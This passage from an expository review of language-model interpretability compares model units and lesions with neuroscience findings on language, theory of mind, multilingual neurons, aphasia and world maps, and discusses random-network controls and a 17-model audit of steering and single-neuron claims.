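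AlKhamissi and colleagues then compared the units with the human language network, using four kinds of text: sentences, scrambled sentences, sentences with made-up content words (as in "Jabberwocky"), and scrambled made-up words. The brain's language areas respond most to the sentences and least to the scrambled made-up words, with the other two in between. The model's language units showed a similar pattern. Part of this is expected, because the localizer selected units that respond more to sentences than to scrambled made-up words. The results for the two intermediate conditions are more informative, and so is the units' weaker response to equations and computer code than to sentences.

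The selected units also predicted brain activity better than random units, but only when the team used a small share of the model's units. A later paper from the same group, *From Language to Cognition* (2025), concludes that the brain's language network matches these models' formal competence better than their functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, while functional competence is using language to do something else, such as reason or recall a fact (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, 2023).

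The lesions differ from aphasia in one important respect. According to the paper, a model without its language units can't understand its input, so it fails every task that comes as text, including arithmetic. A news article from EPFL, the Swiss university where several of the researchers work, instead compares the lesions to strokes that impair language but leave everything else intact.

### Localizers for mathematics and social reasoning

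AlKhamissi and colleagues tried two other localizers from neuroscience. The one for reasoning contrasts hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. The one for theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else thinks, contrasts ten stories about a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign. These localizers worked much less consistently. Only three of the ten models showed specialised units for reasoning, and four showed them for theory of mind.

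Jamaa and colleagues, including AlKhamissi, then tested these two localizers in 11 language models and five models that also handle images. They removed the top 1% of units, a random 1%, or the 1% with the lowest activation. Across six benchmarks, removing the top units never did significantly more damage than both of the other choices. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the least active units did the most damage.

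That last result makes some sense because entries of the residual stream can be negative. If the "least active" units include some that are normally around −8, setting them to zero is a big change.

In the cross-test, removing the units from the arithmetic localizer impaired performance on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than removing the units from the theory-of-mind localizer. A double dissociation requires each set of units to matter most for its own task, but here the arithmetic units mattered more for belief questions and, presumably, for arithmetic too. The arithmetic units may be important for any difficult question.

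The stimuli might be part of the problem. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one of the models in Jamaa's test. They gave it three kinds of problem:

- A character sees where an object is, looks away, and misses someone moving it. Where does she think it is?
- A photograph shows where an object was before someone moved it. Where is it in the photograph?
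- A Python program copies a list and then changes the original. What does the copy contain?

The three tasks, which involve beliefs, code and photographs, each require the model to detect that something represents an earlier state of the world. The team patched one attention head at a time between two prompts and measured how far the answer shifted. Mostly the same heads affected the answer in all three tasks. The heads' effects correlated at 0.90 between beliefs and code, and at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs. A separate group of heads in later layers then retrieved the answer.

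They also took the average difference in those heads' outputs between the two kinds of photograph problem, and added it on belief questions. This moved the model towards the other answer by 23.2 points, compared with 20.9 for the difference taken from belief problems and 15.6 for the one taken from code. (These are differences between the two answers' scores, after subtracting the effect of a random change of the same size.)

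If the model handles beliefs and photographs with the same heads, subtracting its response to one from its response to the other cancels out what the localizer is supposed to find. The subtraction works in people because one brain region responds substantially more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has something specific to beliefs, and they studied attention heads, while the localizer picks entries of the residual stream. But their result is a good reason not to assume that a contrast designed for brains will isolate the same ability in a model.

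### Units that track false beliefs

An earlier study, *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models* (Jamali, Williams and Cai, 2023), compared single units in language models with single neurons recorded in the human prefrontal cortex. Of the 212 neurons, 49 (23%) fired differently depending on whether another person's belief was true or false. The study gave models from four families stories similar to those used in the human recordings. In one story, Ned photographs an apple on a tree and leaves before the wind blows it to the ground. The question is where Ned believes the apple is.

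In one study, each unit's activation was averaged over the words of the question, which was identical for the true-belief and false-belief versions of a story. In models with at least 12 billion parameters, an average of 3.9% of units in the best layer distinguished the two versions, compared with 0.6% in smaller models.

Some of the units Jamali and colleagues counted probably do respond to the content of the stories, even though only 3.9% passed their threshold of *p* < 0.05 and we would normally expect 5% to pass by chance. Their test treated the stories as independent, but each true-belief story had a nearly identical false-belief partner, which makes false positives rarer. In fact, almost no units passed in the early layers. Shuffling the words of the stories gives a better estimate of how many units pass by chance, and in the large models it significantly reduced the number that passed.

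It's less clear that these units respond to beliefs. The human experiment by Jamali et al. (2021) used true-belief and false-belief trials of equal difficulty, but the false-belief questions were much harder for the models, which averaged 52% accuracy on them and 68% on the true-belief questions. A unit that tracks the model's uncertainty could therefore pass the test, and so could one of Sahin's general signals for outdated information.

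The team also trained a classifier to tell from a whole layer's activations which version of the story the model had read. The classifier was right 75% of the time in the large models and 67% in the small ones, even though most of the small models did no better than chance on the false-belief questions. The small models apparently had some of the information without using it to answer. The study included no ablations, so it can't show whether the large models used the information.

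### Neurons for French, or for the Latin alphabet?

A model could also lose one language and keep the others, as a few bilingual patients do. Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for the neurons this would require. For each neuron, they measured the share *pₖ* of tokens in each language *k* on which its activation is above zero. They then converted these shares into proportions and calculated the entropy, which is low if one or two languages account for most of the activity:

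$$q_k=\frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j},\qquad H=-\sum_k q_k\ln q_k$$

Suppose a neuron is active on 30% of French tokens and 1% of tokens in each of two other languages. Dividing each rate by the sum of the three gives 0.94, 0.03 and 0.03, which have an entropy of about 0.28. A neuron equally active in all three languages has an entropy of 1.10. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, after excluding those that were not often active in any language.

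Switching off a language's neurons mainly made the models worse at that language. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar result when they removed a single French neuron. The pattern is close to a double dissociation because it holds across several languages, with performance in each falling most when its own neurons are switched off.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron shared by several languages can still be labelled "language-specific" for each of them. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) criticises the method for reducing each activation to on or off, which can make it miss neurons. For example, a neuron whose activation is always around 0.1 in Spanish and 5 in French gets the same entropy as one that activates equally in both.

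*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) argues that multilingual models encode a language's writing system more than its structure. A "Russian" neuron might therefore detect Cyrillic letters rather than the Russian language. To check, we could remove the neuron and test the model on Bulgarian, which also uses Cyrillic, and on Russian written in Latin letters.

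### The closest thing to a double dissociation

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for separate abilities. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

The researchers used pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, instead of a localizer. They looked for MLP neurons whose activation differed between the two problems and affected the answer. For each task, they removed the signal of the top 0.1% of neurons and tested the model on the other 45 tasks.

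| Neurons removed | Drop in accuracy on other tasks in the same area | Drop in accuracy in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Performance in each area fell much more when the models lost that area's neurons than when they lost another area's. The kinds of error also fit this pattern. Models without the language neurons made grammatical mistakes but mostly still reasoned correctly, while models without the physical reasoning neurons reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

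Han and colleagues removed a neuron's signal by giving it the activation from the other version of the problem. This method could miss a neuron that is essential for grammar. The grammar of 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 is the same, so a grammar neuron should have nearly the same activation for both, and swapping the two values would do nothing. The team got similar results when they set the neurons to zero or to their averages, which largely addresses this problem.

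This set of language neurons is also much narrower than AlKhamissi's language network. Comparing a pair like "the key is" and "the keys are" identifies neurons that distinguish singular from plural but misses any neuron the model needs equally for both. This probably explains why the models could still read an arithmetic problem after losing the selected neurons. Several of the eight language tasks are also variations on grammatical agreement, so part of the 20.4% may come from tasks that are almost the same.

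Even within one of the four areas, two tasks shared only 12.9% of their top neurons on average, though this was well above the 3.0% for tasks in different areas. The separation between social reasoning and code doesn't contradict Sahin's finding of shared attention heads, because Han's team studied MLP neurons, and only two of their nine social tasks were about beliefs and goals.

This study is stronger than most because it compares areas. By contrast, *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that removing key neurons for verbs in Llama 3 distorted 46.3% of verbs, compared with 4.5% when random neurons were removed. This shows that the neurons matter for verbs, but to show a selective deficit, we would also need to know what removing them does to nouns.

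### Giving a model aphasia

Two studies from 2026 compared damaged models with patients. Roll and colleagues damaged five models of about 1 billion parameters by zeroing 25% to 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check 112,426 outputs for symptoms of aphasia, and compared the results with 6,000 speech samples from people with and without aphasia.

Damage to feed-forward layers led to more vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while damage to attention caused relatively more problems with fluency and word form. The difference was reliable across model families but small. For example, text with an unclear meaning was only 2.2 percentage points more common than average after feed-forward damage. We could therefore infer very little about which part was damaged from the symptoms in a single output.

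The symptoms also depended on which layers were damaged. Some grammatical symptoms, such as missing function words and very short sentences, were most common after damage to the earliest layers. Several problems with meaning also peaked in the first half of the model. False starts and errors in the form of words peaked about 60% of the way through, and damage beyond about 70% had almost no effect. Roll and colleagues were surprised by this order, because we usually think of meaning as a higher-level matter than pronunciation. They speculate that the later layers turn a decision into words. Another possibility is that early damage causes the most severe symptoms simply because it disrupts every layer after it.

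The damaged models' symptoms didn't much resemble those of people with aphasia. People with aphasia often can't find a word, and this symptom appeared in 22.2% of the human samples but only 0.3% of the models' outputs. The models got stuck in repetition four times as often as the patients did (43.4% against 10.9%), partly because they always chose the most likely next token. In models with 7 billion parameters, damage to a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, perhaps because other layers could make up for it.

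*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more targeted search for sets of attention heads whose removal made a model's answer look like Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, or aphasia in general. The researchers first trained a classifier on transcripts of patients and healthy speakers retelling *Cinderella* or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts across 11 models. With 101 heads removed, Llama-2-13B-chat began its *Cinderella* with "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me."

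The search tried many sets of heads until a classifier detected the intended type of aphasia in the model's answer, and the sets it found mostly worked only for that answer. On new prompts, the models still had language problems, but only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type of aphasia. The lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia also shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller of the two. So these lesions cause general damage that happens to resemble one type of aphasia on one story, rather than impairing grammar and meaning separately.

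Steering produced the intended type of aphasia more often than lesioning did. The team took the difference of means between transcripts from patients with one type of aphasia and from healthy speakers, and added that direction to an undamaged model. On new prompts, the classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 answers, compared with 1 of 139 when the same models were lesioned. The directions for the two types were very similar, with a median cosine of 0.79 to 0.90, but the small difference was enough to separate the types. One possible explanation is that a direction can describe how Broca's aphasia sounds even if there is no set of heads whose loss would cause it.

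Attempts to reverse these lesions weren't specific either. Removing the matching aphasia direction from a damaged model stopped its answer from looking like the intended aphasia in 53 of 54 cases, but removing a random direction did so in 50 or 51. Nearly all the answers became gibberish rather than healthy speech.

### Can a model lose language and keep its facts?

To separate language from factual knowledge, we need damage that removes facts but spares language, and damage that does the reverse. There is some evidence for the first kind. When Yona and colleagues reversed the Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, the model stopped recalling facts about Obama but still wrote fluently. However, this result covers facts about only one entity, not factual knowledge in general.

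The reverse is harder to find. In the *Cinderella* study, the researchers also asked the damaged models multiple-choice questions about world history and general facts. The lesions typically cut the probability of the right answer by more than half (a median drop of 0.89 in its natural logarithm). A drop of that size would reduce a probability of 60% to about 25%, which is no better than guessing among four options. Most of the damaged models could still answer "yes" when asked if they knew the story of Cinderella, but a model can say yes without knowing the story.

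These models may still have had the facts but been unable to understand the questions. Neurologists can avoid this problem by testing a patient with pictures or written sums, but a text-only model can receive questions only as text.

Han's language lesions come closer, because the models could evidently still read the problems. Accuracy on tasks outside language hardly changed, and some of the physical tasks also require knowledge about the world, such as which materials float or dissolve. None of the 46 tasks, though, tested recall of facts like the capital of Ireland. A 2026 study by Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, which Han and colleagues mention, did include such recall and found some separation between formal language tasks and functional ones. But it grouped factual recall with reasoning, so the overall result doesn't show how separate facts are from language.

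A model that accepts images would allow a fairer test. AlKhamissi has suggested removing the language network from such a model and then giving it visual tasks, such as identifying objects. If the model could no longer read but could still match a photograph of the Eiffel Tower to a map of Paris, that would supply the missing half of the dissociation, in which knowledge survives the loss of language.

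## Which findings survive stricter controls?

Neuroscientists have learned to distrust some of the methods that language-model researchers borrowed from them. Two of their best-known warnings about these methods come from experiments on a dead fish and an old computer chip.

### The salmon and the microprocessor

For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest in 8,064 small blocks of the scan, called voxels. Sixteen voxels seemed to respond, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

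The team had used a common threshold, which a voxel with no real response passes by chance about once in 1,000 tries. Among 8,064 voxels, about eight would be expected to pass by chance. When the team corrected for the number of comparisons, no voxels passed, even at a much looser threshold. Searching hundreds of thousands of neurons for one that responds to Paris carries the same risk of false positives.

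A result can also mislead when it isn't due to chance. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip used in the Apple I. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the other 385 affected only one or two games, so a few looked like "Donkey Kong transistors".

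The simulation gives the same result every time, but the label is still wrong. Each transistor does a tiny part of some general job, such as adding two numbers. Suppose one transistor handles a carry that, of the three games tested, only *Donkey Kong* needs while it loads. Removing that transistor breaks only *Donkey Kong*, but a fourth game might need the same carry. Jonas and Kording found a similar problem with recordings. Some transistors' activity closely followed the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although they had no direct role in setting it.

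Reversing the Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B damaged recall about Obama but not Trump, which looks uncomfortably like disabling a transistor and breaking *Donkey Kong* but not *Space Invaders*. However, the chip reads each game from memory, so none of its transistors could contain *Donkey Kong*, whereas a language model's knowledge has to be somewhere in its weights. Activating the Obama neuron could also make the model answer a question as if it were about Obama, while switching on a transistor during *Space Invaders* won't start *Donkey Kong*.

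### Language models that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a method finds meaningful structure in it, we should be suspicious when the same method finds similar structure in a trained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that researchers should routinely compare their results on trained models with results on random networks.

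In one experiment, researchers trained linear probes on BERT's activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then did the same with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights. The probes on the trained model beat guessing at every layer, but the researchers could not statistically distinguish them from the probes on the random copies at any layer.

A probe can detect sentiment in a random network's outputs because the network scrambles its input without erasing it. "Wonderful" and "awful" still have different vectors after passing through the network, so the probe can learn which words are common in good reviews. Its success shows that good and bad reviews contain different words, but not that BERT has learned anything about sentiment.

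Méloux and colleagues propose a simple test. Apply the same method to the trained model and to *B* randomised ones, and calculate

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of randomised models that score at least as high}}{B+1}.$$

If two of 100 randomised models match the trained one, *p* is 3/101, or about 0.03. With only 20 randomised models, the lowest possible *p* is 1/21, which is still below the usual cutoff of 0.05.

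The right control depends on the claim. Shuffling the labels tests only whether a result is due to chance. Randomising all the weights tests whether training matters, and randomising everything except the token vectors tests whether the trained layers add anything to those vectors. Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to report how uncertain an explanation is. If several explanations fit equally well, as with two redundant Paris neurons, researchers should report all of them.

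SAEs have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. In many cases, especially in the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones.

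The scores fell to near chance when the team gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. The random networks' features therefore seem to depend on each token always having the same vector. Most of these features responded to only one token or a handful of tokens, and a feature active only on the word "Paris" is easy to describe. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens.

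A good description score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. But some SAE features have stronger evidence. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude responds to the bridge's name in several scripts and to photographs of it, and there is no reason to expect a random network to give those inputs similar vectors. Heap and colleagues claim only that the usual average scores can't show that SAEs find what trained models learn, not that SAEs miss it.

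In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 at making targeted changes to the model's answers.

One version was less random than it sounds, though, because its supposedly frozen features could still learn a lot. Each feature's direction could move during training as long as its cosine with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, the starting direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction the SAE might learn. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, the feature can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with that direction.

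Some tests do separate real features from random ones. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), an SAE with random directions does much worse than a trained one at controlling a known circuit, which picks the right name to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for features directly in the entries of the residual stream. In two of three untrained models, the search recovered none of the 175 features tested, and in the third it recovered 11. An open-ended search of the same three models found only one feature, which responded to an incoherent set of words including "widely", "itched" and "installed".

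### How the 17-model audit worked

Wu and colleagues audited 17 open-weight models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, combining several controls other than random networks. They tested four supposed parallels with the brain: concepts, numbers, maps and separate systems for different languages.

The audit had four main rules:

- Choose neurons, directions and settings on one set of examples, and score them on another.
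- Measure the strength of steering relative to the length of the model's residual stream.
- Check that the effect is specific. The Paris direction should favour Paris over Tokyo, the Tokyo direction should do the opposite, and random directions should do neither.
- Compare the result with what shuffled labels or made-up concepts produce.

The second rule matters because the residual stream is longer in some models than in others. Suppose its length is 100 in one model and 400 in another. Adding a vector of length 40 changes the first by 40% of its length and the second by only 10%, so we can't fairly compare the results. Wu and colleagues instead used

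$$x_{\text{new}}=x+c\,\lVert x\rVert\,\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert},$$

where *d* is the concept's direction and *c* is the strength. If *c* is 0.2, the added vector is always a fifth as long as the residual stream. This makes the sizes comparable, but the same relative push could still have different effects in two models.

### Steering works, but the trend disappears

To steer a model towards Paris, the team added a difference-of-means direction while the model processed neutral prompts. They then measured how much more likely words such as "France" and "Eiffel" became, relative to words about Tokyo.

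Larger models in Alibaba's Qwen3 series initially seemed easier to steer because of three choices: raw units for the steering strength, a fixed layer and strength for every model, and a simple measure of the target word's probability. Correcting any one of them removed the trend, which shows how easily ordinary choices can create one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers hadn't claimed that steering works better in larger models, so this result doesn't refute an established finding.

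With all the controls, steering had a significant effect at every model size. In the five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 71% and 100% of the 24 concepts passed all the specificity tests. The effect rose by an estimated 0.31 for each doubling in model size, but this trend was not significant (95% confidence interval −0.11 to +0.73).

That interval is probably too narrow, because the team calculated it by resampling the concepts, which ignores the unexplained differences between models. From the smallest model to the largest, the five effects were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1. An ordinary regression through those five points gives an interval of about −3.7 to +4.3 per doubling in size. That range includes both a large rise and a large fall, so we can't tell from five models whether the effect changes with model size.

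Steering also "works" here in a fairly narrow sense. The team scored the probabilities of chosen words, so a direction could do well even at a strength that would ruin a longer text. In one example from Llama 3.1 8B, a strength of 0.2 added a "charming Parisian street" and the Eiffel Tower to a story, but at 0.35 the model mostly repeated "Parisian" and "Paris France". The main test chose from strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, most of them above 0.35.

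The results for models with 24 billion parameters or more are rougher still, because the team tried fewer layers and strengths and stored the weights at lower precision. The lower precision probably isn't a serious problem, since a 32-billion-parameter model gave similar results at two precisions. The effects of size, family and training are harder to separate, because the model families come in different sizes and only some models had extra training to follow instructions.

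### What shape is a number neuron?

Some number neurons in the brain have bell-shaped responses. Each fires most for a particular number and less for numbers on either side of it. A neuron could instead be monotonic, meaning that its activation only rises or only falls as the number grows.

Wu and colleagues gave each model the numbers from 1 to 40 and found neurons that tracked them closely in all 17 models. When they selected neurons by linear correlation with the number, every neuron they found was monotonic, but this method can hardly find any other kind. A neuron that peaks at 20 may have the same activation at 10 and 30, so its linear correlation will be close to zero however reliably it responds.

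The team then picked neurons by how well a curve fitted them, and found bell-shaped neurons in every model. These made up 13% to 43% of the 30 best-fitting neurons in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, but at most 10% in the Qwen models. The shares depend on how pronounced a peak must be to count.

The range of numbers tested probably matters too, because a neuron that peaks at 60 would look monotonic in a test that stops at 40. This experiment therefore can't show whether a neuron is monotonic in general.

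The team compared the bell-shaped neurons' responses to "17" and "seventeen" to check whether these neurons respond to a number's size or only to its digits. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the two response curves correlated at 0.59 to 0.70 on average, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. The bell-shaped neurons therefore seem to track size to some extent, though the evidence was weaker in most of the Qwen models.

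### A map, or a list of countries?

The world map was the audit's most consistent result. Linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of held-out cities in all 17 models, with an *R*² of 0.43 to 0.68. When the team shuffled the coordinates, *R*² fell to around zero.

This result doesn't involve choosing neurons or steering strengths, and Wu and colleagues argue that this makes it robust. But shuffling the coordinates only rules out chance. Any set of vectors that makes French cities similar to each other would also pass this test.

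Méloux and colleagues ran a stricter comparison on a small Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The token vectors alone predicted the locations of places around the world with an *R*² of about 0.45, and with about 0.38 after passing through layers with random weights. The trained layers did only slightly better than the token vectors, although by the end of the model their advantage over the random layers was far too large to be due to chance. In this model, most of the location information was already in the token vectors before they reached the first layer.

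The trained layers contribute more in larger models. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested static word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every context, on the places that Gurnee and Tegmark had used. Averaging the vectors of the words in each place name gave an *R*² of 0.47 to 0.59, compared with about 0.87 for Llama 2 7B.

Most of Llama's advantage came from putting places in the right country. Guessing the average position of each place's country gives an *R*² of about 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between Llama's predictions and the true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, which is weak but better than the static vectors, which scored below 0.1.

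Barenholtz also tried static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which gave each place called Georgia its own vector. These reached an *R*² of 0.79, although half of their predictions were wrong by more than 2,400 kilometres, compared with about 760 for Llama. The comparison favours the article vectors in one way, because each is already tied to a particular Georgia, while Llama has to infer which one is meant from the name.

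When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the training data, every method did worse on it than guessing the continent's average position. A model with a general system of coordinates should do better. These results support the claim that Llama 2 stores roughly where a place is, but they could mostly come from information about its country and a little about where it lies within that country.

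### Which language can a model lose?

For the language test, Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by their activation multiplied by its gradient, which estimates how much each neuron affects the model's predictions. They then set the top neurons for Chinese or English to zero.

In one example from Llama 3.1 8B, removing the Chinese neurons raised the loss by 10.7 per token on a Chinese sentence but by only 0.5 on an English one. The increase made a typical correct token in the Chinese sentence about 44,000 times less likely. Removing Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but removing English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five.

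Only those five models showed a double dissociation, which requires both halves. When the team combined the halves into a single test, all 17 models showed some selectivity.

The difference between Chinese and English disappeared when Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by how much their activations differed between the languages, so the results don't show that only Chinese has its own neurons. In the nine models they tested this way, the Chinese lesions were selective in seven and the English lesions were also selective in seven. They describe this as a reversal of the asymmetry, although the counts are equal.

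The two rankings may find different neurons. A neuron can be very active on English text without affecting the predictions much, while a neuron that strongly affects English predictions may also matter for Chinese. The test used only 12 held-out sentences per language, and it can't distinguish neurons for the Chinese language from neurons for Chinese characters.

### Why one neuron worked in one study and failed in another

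The audit's results were much weaker for single neurons than for directions. In a representative model, the most selective neurons' *d′* fell from about 6 to about 2 on new sentences, and for several concepts it fell below the *d′* for made-up concepts. Forcing one of the most selective neurons to a high activation degraded the model's output but didn't produce text about the concept.

This experiment was very different from the entity-cell experiments, in which Yona and colleagues often got the model to answer correctly by activating a single neuron. The results may therefore not contradict each other, though they seem to.

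The clearest entity cells were in Qwen2.5-7B, which wasn't one of the 17 models in the audit. Injection rarely worked in Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B. If the audit's representative model was more like those two, most of its selective neurons would probably fail the injection test.

The layer could also matter. Nearly all the entity cells were in layers 0 to 5, so most of the model could still use their output. Wu and colleagues don't say which layer their neurons were in. A selective neuron in a late layer might become active only after the model has recognised Paris, and forcing it to activate wouldn't recreate the earlier steps.

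Yona and colleagues also chose a very favourable position, the placeholder X in a question, where the model needs a name. If a neuron for Paris is active at "the" or "is" in an ordinary sentence, later layers may not use its signal. The average entity vector at X also contributed to the effect, whereas a neuron forced to activate in neutral text would have to introduce a new subject by itself.

The two teams also defined success differently. The injection test scored only the first token of the answer, so an injection could succeed even if the model would have written nonsense after it. Under the other team's standard, the same intervention could count as degraded output.

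The entity-cell experiment would pass some of the audit's controls and fail others. Yona and colleagues chose each neuron using short phrases and tested it on separate questions, which satisfies the rule about held-out data. The effect was also specific, since activating the wrong entity's neuron almost never worked. But they chose each entity's injection strength using the same questions they then scored.

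A fairer test would choose one strength using half of the entities and test it on the other half. It would also activate the Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B with and without the average vector at X. If the neuron worked only with the average vector, both studies would support the conclusion that a single neuron can identify an entity but can't introduce one by itself.
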